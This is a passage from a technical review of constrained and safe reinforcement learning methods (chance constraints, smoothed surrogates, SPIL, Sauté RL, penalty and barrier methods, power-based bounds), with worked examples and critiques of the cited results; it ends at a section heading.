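Chen and colleagues' direct method avoids this loss. Its gradient has the likelihood-ratio form given earlier, the mean of G · Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), where G is 1 if every step of the run is safe and 0 otherwise.

In an ordinary policy gradient, each action gets credit only for later rewards. Here every action has the same weight G, because one unsafe step makes the whole run a failure. This makes the estimate noisy, and their improved version replaces G for the action at step t with

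1{safe up to step t} · P(safe from step t + 1 onwards | s_t, a_t).

A learned model supplies the second factor. If a run first becomes unsafe at step 61, the original estimate is zero, while the improved one still uses the 61 actions at steps 0 to 60. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of the new weights over a run has lower variance. They acknowledge that this gives only an intuition about the gradient's variance, because the proof omits the ∇ log π terms.

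The general gradient formula of Mestres and colleagues also allows the algorithm to reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, which can be any quantity calculated from the history before the action. This does not change the mean of the estimate. With a baseline of 0.9, a safe run has weight 0.1 and an unsafe one has weight −0.9, so unsafe runs contribute too.

Chen and colleagues combine their gradient with a Lagrange multiplier updated with step size η. If the algorithm maximises the Lagrangian to within ε in every round, the long-run average return is at most η(1 − δ)²/2 + ε below the optimum. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the first term is about 0.004. The probability of safety, averaged over all the policies from training, is at least 1 − δ, but the last policy may still violate the constraint. Their practical algorithm takes only one gradient step per round, and these bounds do not cover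 it.

### Sigmoid and ramp functions

If the designer has a differentiable model of the environment, an algorithm can differentiate the cost through the model, which usually takes less data than estimating gradients from action probabilities. As the indicator of a violation has zero slope on both sides of the limit, the algorithm needs a smooth replacement. A common choice is the sigmoid

σ_τ(C) = 1/(1 + exp(−(C − d)/τ)),

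which rises from near 0 to near 1 as the cost C passes the limit d. Most of the rise occurs within 2τ on either side. The surrogate constraint is E[σ_τ(C)] ≤ δ.

In the running example, where the true violation probability is 1% and the best Chernoff bound is 19.9%, the average sigmoid is 1.66% at τ = 1 and 1.004% at τ = 0.5. The sigmoid approximates the probability well here because no costs fall near the limit.

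The sigmoid can understate the probability of violation when costs lie just above the limit. Suppose that the limit is d = 5 and a policy has cost 5.1 in 8% of runs and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, the sigmoid counts each violation as 0.55, so the average is 4.4%. The policy passes at δ = 5% even though it violates the limit in 8% of runs. Training can easily produce such policies, since an agent that earns more reward by incurring more cost will tend to have costs close to the limit. However, the sigmoid exceeds one half for every violation, so P(C > d) is less than 2E[σ_τ(C)]. Requiring an average of at most δ/2 therefore gives a conservative surrogate for any τ.

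A ramp that reaches 1 at the limit is conservative without this correction. Dal Torrione, Park and Forastiere (2026), in *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference*, use one to decide whom to treat in a public programme when treating one person also affects others. They look for the smallest average probability of treatment that achieves a target mean outcome, and the ramp penalises policies that miss the target. Rewritten for costs with a smoothing width τ, their function is

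- 0 for C ≤ d − τ,
- 2((C − d + τ)/τ)² for d − τ < C ≤ d − τ/2,
- 1 − 2((d − C)/τ)² for d − τ/2 < C < d,
- 1 for C ≥ d.

The two quadratic pieces meet with the same slope, so the function has a continuous derivative. It is never below the indicator of a violation, and it is zero for costs more than τ below the limit. Its average therefore lies between P(C > d) and P(C > d − τ). The table compares the two functions at τ = 0.5 and d = 5, with all remaining runs at zero cost.

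| Costs | True violation probability | Average sigmoid | Average ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1% of runs | 1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 5.1 in 8% of runs | 8% | 4.4% | 8% |
| 4.9 in 8% of runs | 0% | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| Exactly 5 in 20% of runs, 10 in 1% | 1% | 11% | 21% |

At δ = 5%, the ramp correctly rejects the policy in the second row but also rejects those in the last two rows, which both meet the true constraint. Reducing τ below 0.1 removes the error in the third row, because the ramp is then zero at a cost of 4.9.

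Dal Torrione and colleagues apply the ramp to the estimated mean outcome of the whole population, so their results do not directly concern a violation probability. They prove that, as the ramp's width tends to zero, the best penalised value exceeds the true optimum by an amount proportional to the width. The proof requires that, near the optimal policy, the share of people treated changes smoothly with the policy and some direction of policy change improves the outcome at a steady rate.

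### The indicator-like function in SPIL

Peng and colleagues' method, separated proportional-integral Lagrangian (SPIL), smooths every step of a run instead of its total cost. Let z be the safety margin at a step, such as the distance left before a car is too close to the one ahead. It is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Their function is

φ(z, τ) = (1 + b₁τ)/(1 + b₂τ exp(−z/τ)), with 0 < b₂ < b₁/(1 + b₁) and 0 < τ < 1.

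The method multiplies the values of φ over N steps in each run, and the average product across runs, Φ, approximates the probability that all the steps are safe. The longer paper on the method uses b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.45. The shorter one, *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021), lists b₁ = 0.45 and b₂ = 1, which breaks its own condition on the constants.

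Φ overstates the probability of safety because φ is always greater than the indicator of a safe step. When z ≥ 0, the indicator is 1, and φ is above 1 because the exponential is at most 1 and b₂ < b₁. When z < 0, the indicator is 0 and φ is still positive. A policy could therefore satisfy Φ ≥ 1 − δ and still violate the true constraint.

The error can be large. In a test with a wheeled robot, Peng and colleagues used τ = 0.07 and 25 steps. For a run that stays far from the limit, the product is then 1.07²⁵, or about 5.4, which cannot be a probability. The robot had to keep its center at least 0.9 m from that of a moving obstacle. Both had a radius of 0.4 m, so they would touch at 0.8 m. If z is the distance in meters minus 0.9, φ at contact is 0.95, close to its value for a safe step.

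Peng and colleagues use Φ only for its gradient. To check the constraint, they simulate 4,096 runs from the model and count the safe ones. A poor approximation can slow learning or push it in the wrong direction, but it does not make this count less accurate.

The shortfall from the required safety probability then sets the weight on the safety gradient. One part of the weight is proportional to the current shortfall and the other to the accumulated shortfall. The accumulated part can grow quickly when the initial policy is unsafe. With a required probability of 99.9%, it shrinks by at most 0.001 per update, even when every run is safe. An excess of 0.5 therefore takes at least 500 updates to disappear, and the policy is needlessly cautious until then. To prevent this, SPIL pauses or slows the accumulation when the shortfall is large.

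Peng and colleagues tested SPIL on a simulated car that earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car. The gap had to stay above 2 m for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds, with probability 90% or 99.9%. Over five training runs, SPIL met both requirements and earned more reward than the ordinary Lagrangian method, whose policies oscillated at the 90% requirement. A fixed penalty missed the required probability at both weights tested. SPIL reached the 99.9% requirement in about 250 updates, at least five times faster than a version that did not differentiate through the model. Across different settings at the 90% requirement, SPIL's average probability of safety ranged from 88.2% to 91.6%, so it keeps the probability near the requirement but not reliably above it.

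The trained policy also controlled the wheeled robot in five scenarios, in two of which the obstacle moved aggressively. The robot avoided the obstacle in all five and kept the required distance most of the time. Five scenarios are too few to check whether the policy meets the required safety probability of 99%.

### When the gradients converge

Using Φ only to compute gradients depends on a convergence result. As τ → 0, the gradient of Φ converges to the gradient of the true safety probability, uniformly over a small ball around the current policy parameters. Peng and colleagues attribute the proof to a 2019 paper by Geletu, Hoffmann and Li and say only that its assumptions are mild.

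For a sigmoid and a single limit, it is possible to see what such a result requires. The average sigmoid is a weighted average of violation probabilities at nearby limits:

E[σ_τ(C)] = ∫ w(x) · P(C > d + τx) dx,

where w is the derivative of the standard sigmoid, a bell-shaped function that integrates to 1. As τ shrinks, all the limits d + τx move towards d. The surrogate's gradient therefore converges to the true one if the gradient of P(C > y) with respect to the policy is bounded for all y and continuous at y = d. This usually holds when random disturbances spread the cost smoothly around the limit.

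Convergence can fail when the cost equals d with positive probability. Suppose that a governor holds a car's speed at exactly the limit of 5 in 20% of runs and fails in 1%, when the speed reaches 10. The violation probability is 1% at this limit but 21% at limits slightly below it. The sigmoid counts each run at the limit as half a violation, so its average tends to 11% as τ approaches 0. If a policy change makes the car reach the governed speed in another 1% of runs, the surrogate rises by half a percentage point while the true probability stays the same. The ramp also fails because it counts every run at the limit as a full violation, so its average tends to 21%. SPIL's φ tends to 1 at a margin of zero, so it counts runs at the limit as safe and converges to the correct value in this example. It would fail under Peng and colleagues' own constraint, which counts a margin of exactly zero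 as unsafe.

The true gradient may not exist. If the cost is deterministic and equals a policy parameter θ, the violation probability jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 5. The sigmoid's slope there is 1/(4τ), which grows without bound as τ → 0.

This problem arises in a common setup, where the cost counts unsafe steps and the limit is d = 0. Every safe run then has a cost exactly at the limit, so the sigmoid counts it as half a violation for every τ. Moving the limit to 0.5 removes the probability mass from the limit without changing the true constraint, because the count is always a whole number. However, a count still has no useful slope for an algorithm that differentiates through a model. SPIL addresses this by using a continuous margin.

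### Training humanoid and aerial robots

Mestres and colleagues tried the joint probability first when they trained real robots. They report that constraining it tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse. For their experiments they returned to the additive relaxation, with a per-step cost that depends on the safety margin z:

- −(δ/(T + 1)) · (1 − exp(−z)) in a safe state,
- 1 − δ/(T + 1) in an unsafe state.

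The expected total must be at most zero. Without the factor 1 − exp(−z), this would be Paternain and colleagues' constraint. The factor reduces the credit for safe steps near the boundary, which encourages the robot to keep its distance and makes the surrogate stricter. If z is 0.1 at every safe step, the credit is 9.5% of its full value, and the permitted number of unsafe steps falls by about the same factor. The smoothing doesn't remove the main discontinuity, since the cost still jumps from 0 to almost 1 at the boundary.

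They also discounted the cost because this worked better in practice. Discounting weakens the guarantee, since violations late in the run count for little. Mestres and colleagues prove that the violation probability is then at most κδ, where

κ = (1 − γ^(T+1)) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γ^T).

The excess disappears as γ → 1 for a fixed number of steps. But in the experiments, the humanoid made 500 decisions per episode and the drone made 1,000. At γ = 0.99, for example, κ would be about 30 for the humanoid and 2,300 for the drone, and the drone's guarantee would be vacuous for any δ above about 0.0004. A smaller allowance per step restores the guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative.

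Each policy update follows the direction closest to the reward gradient that also keeps the estimated constraint under control. If v is the expected total cost, the update direction ξ has to satisfy

αv + ∇v · ξ + (b/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where α and b are positive constants. When v is below zero, the update may raise it, but by less and less as it approaches zero. When v is above zero, the update has to reduce it. Mestres and colleagues prove that a policy that starts safe stays close to the safe range throughout training with high probability, apart from errors due to biased estimates and limited samples. The theorem requires far more data than they used. For a network with 100,000 parameters, gradient estimates bounded by 1, an error of 0.1 and a 0.1% chance of failure per update, it would require about 400 million runs for each update.

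The humanoid was a Unitree G1, which they trained in simulation on three tasks with episodes of 10 seconds:

- For walking, the base of the robot had to stay at least 0.67 m high, with roll within 0.35 radians and pitch within 0.5, and the center of pressure had to remain within the area between its foot contacts.
- For squatting, the base had to stay at least 0.4 m high.
- For crawling, the base and head had to stay below a ceiling that fell from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training.

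They compared the method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm with no constraint, over five random seeds. With the same reward, the method violated the constraints much less often in walking and reached a comparable return. In squatting and crawling, it respected the height limits, while PPO did not. In squatting, it was also safer than Constrained Policy Optimization and earned more reward, and it was safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO at a very similar reward. PPO with a well-chosen safety penalty did about as well, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task.

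The drone, a Crazyflie, had to avoid obstacles, some of which flew towards it, and reach a target that moved every 5 seconds. Here the PPO baseline was penalized for entering the safety margin, for being about to enter it within half a second, and for collisions. The constrained method had a low violation rate throughout training and a return comparable to PPO's, while PPO achieved a higher return but was less safe. Larger penalties made PPO's training unstable.

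Policies for both robots worked on the hardware without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The comparable returns fit Chen and colleagues' explanation of the multiplier, since the conservative constraint lowers the return only slightly when a task has a safe solution with a nearly equal return. The experiments do not establish that the violation probability is below a chosen δ. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased by amounts they cannot bound tightly, and that the sample-size and step-size conditions of their theorems did not hold.

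## Penalties, barriers and exponents for limits that must never be broken

To limit the violation probability, the designer must choose an acceptable failure rate δ, but for some failures no positive rate is acceptable. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing a plane, where success with probability 0.99 may not be enough. Even with δ set to one in a million per trip, a fleet that makes a million trips a day could average one violation a day. The worst-case constraint, P(C ≤ d) = 1, sets δ to zero.

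The worst-case constraint is also less sensitive to errors in the model because it depends only on which outcomes are possible. A designer who underestimates the chance of a skid by a factor of ten can still correctly judge whether the constraint is met, as long as the model includes skids. However, Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint can be too restrictive for some applications.

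### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", turns the worst-case constraint into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Like the methods for chance constraints described earlier, it adds the remaining budget z to the state. The budget starts at d and changes after each step:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c(s_t, a_t))/γ.

Dividing by γ restates the budget in terms of costs at the next step. With d = 5, γ = 0.9 and a first cost of 2, the agent has 3 units left, which allows a cost of 3.33 one step later. Because costs are never negative, a budget that falls below zero stays there, so the cumulative cost stays within d if and only if z is at least zero at every step.

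The method then gives the agent the usual reward r(s_t, a_t) while z_t ≥ 0, and −Δ at every step once z_t < 0. Any standard algorithm can maximise this new reward, since the problem no longer has a constraint.

The best action can depend on the remaining budget, as it can under a chance constraint. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot with two safe paths through a hazard. The paths cross halfway, and switching from one to the other there can break the limit, so the robot has to track how much of the budget it has already used.

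Sootla and colleagues prove that, for every finite Δ, the new problem has a Bellman equation and an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the remaining budget. As Δ → ∞, the optimal value falls steadily to its value under an infinite penalty. If some policy has a finite value under the infinite penalty, an optimal policy for that penalty also solves the worst-case problem. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state and action. It shows only that the values converge, and they warn that in some settings the policy for a large Δ may not be close to the safe one.

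Discounting affects how large Δ has to be. At γ = 0.99, a penalty that starts after 500 steps has less than 1% of the weight of one that starts immediately, so it takes a much larger Δ to deter late violations.

Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and ran most of the policies 100 times. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, Sauté versions of three standard algorithms stayed within the budget in every run, while Lagrangian methods and CPO sometimes exceeded it. But 500 runs without a violation are consistent with a violation probability of about 0.6%. On a harder navigation task from Safety Gym, a few runs did exceed the budget, and a few others earned little reward because the agent prioritized safety.

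The choice of Δ made little difference on a double pendulum with a budget of 40. Raising Δ from 0 to 100 slightly reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, and raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, because these values are far larger than the ordinary cost of a step in this task, which lies between 0 and 1. Removing the budget from the state did more harm than changing Δ, as the agent then left much of its budget unused and performed the task considerably worse.

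Because the budget is part of the state, one policy can work for several limits. Agents trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 respected budgets of 40 and 80 better than agents trained only with a budget of 60.

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. In their later paper, Sootla and colleagues try to reduce these violations by starting with a strict budget and raising it gradually to d. In one version, a controller compares the observed cost with a reference schedule and adjusts the budget in proportion to the current and accumulated errors. Experiments suggest that this improves safety during training, but Sootla and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to avoid violations completely when the agent has no model of its environment.

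An agent that knows which transitions are possible can avoid violations without any penalty. In a finite task without discounting, the smallest budget that guarantees safety from state s is

B(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + max B(s′) },

where the maximum is over every next state with positive probability. If an action costs 2 and may lead to states that need budgets of 1 or 4, it requires a budget of 6. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, point out that knowing the minimal budget shrinks the part of the state space that the agent has to search. However, an agent that learns from samples can miss a rare transition and therefore set B(s) too low.

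### When a finite penalty is exact

An infinite penalty is often unnecessary. Suppose that the numbers of states, actions and steps are finite, that some policy never breaks the limit, and that breaking it costs Δ once. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them maximises the penalised return. Each either never breaks the limit or breaks it with probability at least q, for some q > 0. If J₀ is the best return without a constraint and J_safe the best return under the worst-case constraint, a policy that breaks the limit cannot be optimal once

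Δ > (J₀ − J_safe)/q.

Above this value, the penalised problem and the worst-case problem have the same solutions. If the policy in the running example has a return of 1 and the best safe policy has a return of 0.9, a penalty above 0.1/0.01 = 10 makes the agent prefer the safe policy. If the violation occurred once in a billion runs, the penalty would have to exceed 100 million.

With continuous actions, there may be no such threshold. Suppose a driver can get √q more return than the best safe policy by accepting a violation probability of q, for any small q. The penalised gain, √q − Δq, is largest at q = 1/(4Δ²). At Δ = 10, the best policy breaks the limit in 0.25% of runs, for a net gain of 0.025. As Δ grows, the violation probability and the gain both tend to zero, but they stay positive for every finite Δ.

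*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, also adds the cumulative cost to the state, but keeps the original reward and subtracts a penalty proportional to the cost C. A run loses λC if it exceeds the limit and nothing otherwise. Each penalty is divided by γ^t so that discounting does not weaken it. At λ = 0 there is no constraint, and as λ → ∞ the problem becomes the worst-case constrained problem.

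They also prove that a finite λ is enough to satisfy the expected-cost constraint. The best penalised return is at least J_safe, and no policy's unpenalised return exceeds J₀. Runs over the limit therefore contribute at most (J₀ − J_safe)/λ to the mean cost under the optimal penalised policy. If runs within the limit contribute at most d − φ under any policy, the mean cost is at most d whenever λ ≥ (J₀ − J_safe)/φ. This bound gives no finite λ if a policy can cost exactly d in every run, because φ is then zero.

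In the example from Jiang and colleagues, two routes have reward 8 and cost 5, a third has reward 3 and cost 3, and the limit is 4. The penalised agent prefers the third route when 8 − 5λ < 3, or λ > 1, although the theorem requires λ ≥ 5. An ordinary Lagrangian also penalises the third route, so it needs λ > 2.5. If every route must have a probability of at least 10%, both methods then give a return of 4 and a mean cost of 3.4 (the paper reports 3.8, which does not match its route costs). Both methods satisfy the expected-cost constraint, but their return is over a quarter below the best possible under it, which is 5.5 and comes from taking the costly routes half the time. Without the minimum probabilities, any λ > 1 makes the penalised agent always take the third route, which is the exact solution of the worst-case problem.

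Jiang and colleagues also consider a penalty on the excess alone, λ(C − d) for runs over the limit. The optimal policy's mean excess is then at most (J₀ − J_safe)/λ. This penalty has no jump at the limit, so an overshoot of 0.01 is penalized by only 0.01λ, and small violations can still gain more reward than the penalty removes at values of λ that prevent large ones.

Some algorithms, including the widely used soft actor-critic, add a bonus for random actions to the reward. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that no finite penalty is exact under such a bonus, for finite problems with deterministic transitions. The optimal policy then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value/ω), where the temperature ω sets the size of the bonus. If a safe action has value 0 and an unsafe one has value 1 − Δ, the agent takes the unsafe action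 with probability

1/(1 + exp((Δ − 1)/ω)).

With ω = 1 and Δ = 10, this is 0.012%. It shrinks rapidly as Δ grows but never reaches zero. The safe action is still more likely for every Δ above 1. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in general, the most likely actions match those of the constrained problem once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. A designer can therefore train with random actions and deploy only the most likely action in each state. In a grid world with a cliff, a higher temperature also kept the deployed policy further from the edge, which made it more robust to random errors in its actions but lengthened its route.

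### Penalties and barriers on the mean cost

Many recent methods penalize the mean cost. This enforces the limit only in expectation, so a single run may still break it however steep the penalty is. The simplest version subtracts w · max(0, E[C] − d) from the return. It is exact if the duality gap is zero and the weight w exceeds the optimal multiplier λ*. Under these conditions, no policy's Lagrangian at λ* exceeds the best constrained return, so any policy whose mean cost is over the limit has a penalized return below that best return.

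A log barrier adds (1/k) log(d − E[C]) to the return, where k sets the barrier's sharpness. This term falls without bound as the mean cost E[C] approaches the limit d, so the policy keeps some distance from the limit. At the optimum, the barrier acts like a multiplier of 1/(k × slack), where the slack is d − E[C]. The product of multiplier and slack is 1/k, and if the problem has zero duality gap, the barrier lowers the return by at most this amount.

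The table compares the best policies under four penalties in the one-step problem from the discussion of duality. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 10, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the limit on mean cost is 5, and λ* is 0.1. In the table, x = E[C] − 5.

| Amount subtracted from the return | Setting | Mean cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| w · max(0, x) | w = 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| −(1/k) log(−x) | k = 20 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
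| (1/k) log(1 + exp(kx)) | k = 20 | 4.89 | 0.489 |
| wx for x ≥ 0, wα(exp(x/α) − 1) for x < 0 | w = 20, α = 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.235 |

The first penalty finds the correct policy, unlike the Lagrangian at λ*. The log barrier loses exactly 1/k = 0.05.

An ordinary log barrier is undefined once the mean cost exceeds the limit, so the agent has to start from a safe policy. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by replacing the barrier with a straight line of slope k when the slack is below 1/k², and the line continues past the limit. Their method, PCPO, also adds a reward for exploring actions that strongly affect the cost when the policy is near the limit. They bound the gap by m/k for m constraints, plus a term for the extra reward that does not shrink as k grows. The penalty's slope never exceeds k, so k has to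 be larger than λ* or the policy gains by exceeding the limit.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on simulated robots with speed limits, setting each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. The table gives the average return and cost over six seeds for PCPO, an earlier log-barrier method (IPO) and a Lagrangian method with trust-region updates.

| Robot and cost limit | IPO: return / cost | Lagrangian: return / cost | PCPO: return / cost |
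|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,096 / 247 | 1,307 / 259 | 1,342 / 239 |
| Walker, 333 | 3,138 / 344 | 2,785 / 295 | 3,572 / 313 |
| Ant, 465 | 3,966 / 505 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,752 / 449 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,835 / 476 | 3,303 / 515 | 3,747 / 432 |

PCPO stayed 3% to 6% under each of the four limits. IPO had a higher return on Ant and HalfCheetah but broke the limit on both. In a sensitivity test, a larger k raised both return and cost, as the theory predicts.

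The third penalty in the table is a smooth version of the first. *P2BPO*, by Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, uses it to give policies a small penalty before they reach the limit. The paper proves that the best penalised return is at most m · ln(2)/k below the true optimum. This bound is one-sided, so a policy that breaks the limit can still have a penalised return far above the optimum. With the theorem's weight of 1, this happens whenever λ* is above 1. The algorithm therefore raises the weight while violations continue.

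Among methods that stayed within the cost limit of 25, P2BPO had the highest return on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, its average cost was 27. IPO exceeded the limit on seven of the eight. On a task where a simulated car has to reach buttons, P2BPO had a cost of 24 but made almost no progress, with a return of −0.2, while IPO had a return of 6.6 at a cost of 143.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the last penalty in the table. Their algorithm, IP3O, rewards the agent for moving further inside the limit, and the parameter α sets how quickly this incentive fades. They state that the solution is the same as for the constrained problem whenever w ≥ λ*, which the table contradicts. At the limit, another unit of slack earns w in incentives and costs only λ* in return, so the policy keeps moving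 inwards until the two are equal. If the exchange rate between cost and return is constant, it stops at a margin of

α log(w/λ*).

In the example this is 0.5 × log(200), or about 2.65. The proof is wrong because it uses an inequality that fails just inside the limit. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the incentive reduces the best attainable reward.

A margin of this size matters less in the IP3O experiments, which used a cost limit of 25, w = 20 and α between 0.1 and 1. On two running tasks, α = 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations, α = 0.5 satisfied the limit best, and larger values brought little further improvement. IP3O had the fewest violations of the methods compared on two of three sets of benchmark tasks. On the third, which used α = 0.1, it was slightly worse than the best method.

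### An augmented Lagrangian for limits at every step

Some limits apply at each moment, such as a maximum speed. A limit on total cost does not enforce them, because low costs at some steps can offset high costs at others. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues require E[g(s_t, a_t)] ≤ 0 at every step t, where g is positive when the agent breaks the limit. This constrains only the mean at each step, so a car that is equally likely to be 1 unit over or under the speed limit at every step satisfies it.

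Their surrogate uses only the positive part, g⁺ = max(0, g), and replaces the reward at each step with

r − λg⁺ − (ρ/2)(g⁺)².

The agent can no longer use safe steps to offset violations. If the expected total of g⁺ is zero, the limit holds at every step with probability one.

The quadratic penalty term, scaled by ρ, shrinks a violation, and the linear term, scaled by λ, can eliminate it. Suppose that exceeding a speed limit by x earns an extra reward of x. With the quadratic term alone, the best policy exceeds the limit by 1/ρ, which is 0.5 at ρ = 2 and 0.01 at ρ = 100 but never zero. With both terms, it exceeds the limit by max(0, 1 − λ)/ρ, which is zero once λ reaches 1, for any ρ. The algorithm repeatedly finds the best policy for the current λ and ρ, raises λ in proportion to the remaining violation, and multiplies ρ by a constant of at least 1.

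Li and colleagues prove that the return of the surrogate's best policy converges to the optimal return as ρ → ∞, under three conditions:

- The set of permitted policies has a non-empty relative interior, and any policy that meets the limit on the discounted total of g also meets it at every step.
- Some optimal policy satisfies g ≤ 0 at every step with certainty, and not merely on average.
- The algorithm finds a global maximum of the surrogate each time.

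Replacing g with g⁺ satisfies the second part of the first condition. But it also rules out strict feasibility, as any cost limit of zero does, and the duality theorem that Li and colleagues rely on requires strict feasibility. In finite problems, linear-programming duality still makes the duality gap zero. The proof of convergence then shows that each policy that breaks the limit becomes suboptimal at some finite ρ. This ρ depends on the policy, so with infinitely many policies there may be no ρ at which the optimal policy is safe.

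In a small grid world and a pendulum task, a larger initial ρ led to faster learning and fewer violations than the ordinary Lagrangian. These tests provide little evidence about the quadratic term, however, because g is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so (g⁺)² equals g⁺ and the surrogate is an ordinary penalty of λ + ρ/2. In the third test, g⁺ is the amount by which a simulated runner's speed exceeds 1, so squaring it does change the penalty. Initial values of ρ that were large enough produced safe policies with similar performance, but at ρ = 2 the runner explored too little and became overly cautious.

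### Raising the total cost to a power

Powers offer another way to give high costs more weight. For a non-negative cost and any exponent p > 0, (C/d)^p is greater than 1 whenever C exceeds d, so Markov's inequality gives

P(C > d) ≤ E[(C/d)^p].

Keeping the right-hand side at or below δ is therefore a conservative surrogate for the violation-probability constraint. In the running example, the bound equals 0.01 · 2^p, which is 2% at p = 1, 4% at p = 2 and 8% at p = 3. With δ = 5%, the policy passes at p = 2 and fails at p = 3, even though its true violation probability is 1%. From p = 7 onwards, the bound exceeds 100%. Raising p loosens the bound on the probability and brings the constraint closer to a limit on the worst-case cost. For large enough p, any policy fails if its cost can exceed d and passes if its largest cost is strictly below d.

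A higher exponent does tighten the bound when ordinary runs have costs near the limit and violations exceed it only slightly. If a policy's cost is 4 in 99% of runs and 5.1 in the rest, with the same limit of 5, the bound is 80% at p = 1, 12% at p = 10 and 1.9% at p = 30, close to the true violation probability of 1%. At higher exponents, the bound rises again. As with the Chernoff surrogate, the best parameter depends on the policy's cost distribution.

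Taking the p-th root gives E[C^p]^(1/p), which is in units of cost and can be compared directly with d. In the running example, this root is 0.1 at p = 1, 1 at p = 2 and 6.3 at p = 10, and it crosses the limit of 5 at p ≈ 6.6. Requiring the root to be at most d is the same as requiring E[(C/d)^p] ≤ 1, which gives no useful bound on the violation probability.

Powers have two advantages over exponentials. Unlike β, p does not need rescaling when the units of cost change, because C/d has no units. Also, E[C^p] is finite for a lognormal cost, whereas the entropic risk is infinite.

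The disadvantage of powers is that the power of a sum is not the sum of the powers. If two steps cost 3 each, the square of their total is 36, but their squares add up to only 18. An algorithm can recover the correct value by including the accumulated cost in the state and setting each step's new cost to the increase in the power of the total. In this example, the new costs are 9 and 27, which add up to 36. The result is an ordinary expected-cost constraint on a larger state.

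Raising each step's cost to a power avoids the larger state, because Σ c_t^p is already additive. But this surrogate mainly limits spikes and only weakly constrains the total. At p = 2, ten steps with a cost of 1 each score 10, one step with a cost of 10 scores 100, and a thousand steps with a cost of 0.01 each score 0.1, although all three runs have a total cost of 10 and exceed a limit of 5. If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the exponent has no effect.

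### Limits on the peak cost

A power of each step's cost is better suited to a limit on the peak, m = max c_t. Over T steps, the sum Σ c_t^p is at least m^p, because it includes the largest term, and at most T · m^p, because no term is larger. Taking the p-th root gives

m ≤ (Σ c_t^p)^(1/p) ≤ T^(1/p) · m.

The same argument for exponentials gives

m ≤ (1/β) log Σ exp(βc_t) ≤ m + log(T)/β.

Both functions are conservative, since neither is ever below the peak. For T = 1,000 the largest possible errors are as follows.

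| Exponent p | Largest factor, T^(1/p) | Parameter β | Largest gap, log(T)/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.6 | 1 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 100 | 0.069 |
| 694 | 1.01 | 691 | 0.01 |

The error reaches these values only when every step has the same cost. If one step has a much higher cost than the others, even a moderate parameter gives a nearly exact result. The power's error is a percentage of the peak, while the exponential's is a fixed amount of cost, so the better choice depends on whether the designer needs relative or absolute accuracy.

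To limit the probability that the peak exceeds a level h, an algorithm can constrain the sum directly, without taking the root:

P(m > h) ≤ E[Σ (c_t/h)^p].

This is an ordinary expected-cost constraint in the original state. It is strict for long runs because every safe step adds a little to the total. With 1,000 steps of equal cost and δ = 1%, the cost per step must stay below 32% of h at p = 10 and below 89% at p = 100.

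The expected peak cost can be computed exactly by adding the highest cost so far to the state and giving each step a cost equal to any increase in that maximum. These increases add up to the peak, so the expected peak becomes an ordinary expected sum of costs. A recursion on the original state that takes the larger of the current cost and the expected future peak is exact when transitions are deterministic, but can be wrong when they are random. For example, suppose the current cost is 4 and the later peak is 0 or 6 with equal probability. The overall peak is then 4 or 6, with a mean of 5, but the recursion compares 4 with the mean later peak of 3 and returns 4.

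A worst-case limit on the peak needs no extra state even when transitions are random. The smallest peak that the agent can guarantee from state s satisfies

M(s) = min over a of max{ c(s, a), max M(s′) },

where the inner maximum is again over all possible next states. An action is permissible if the outer maximum for it is at most h. Earlier costs below h do not affect which actions are permissible later, whereas under a limit on the total they use up the budget. Massiani and colleagues define safety in this way, as staying among states from which the agent can avoid failure at every later step. The recursion has the same weakness as the one for the minimal budget, because a single possible transition that is missing from the data can make an unsafe action look permissible.

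## Treating a tail-risk measure as the constraint itself

Penalties and powers are surrogates for the worst-case constraint, and a designer who uses them would raise Δ or p further if computation allowed it. Some researchers instead treat a measure of the worst outcomes as the constraint itself. In their view, the measure's parameter reflects how much the designer cares about rare harm, so the measure doesn't need to converge to anything else. A designer who wants to limit the average cost of the worst 5% of runs would keep the 5% even with unlimited computing power.

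### The objection to the mean and a reply

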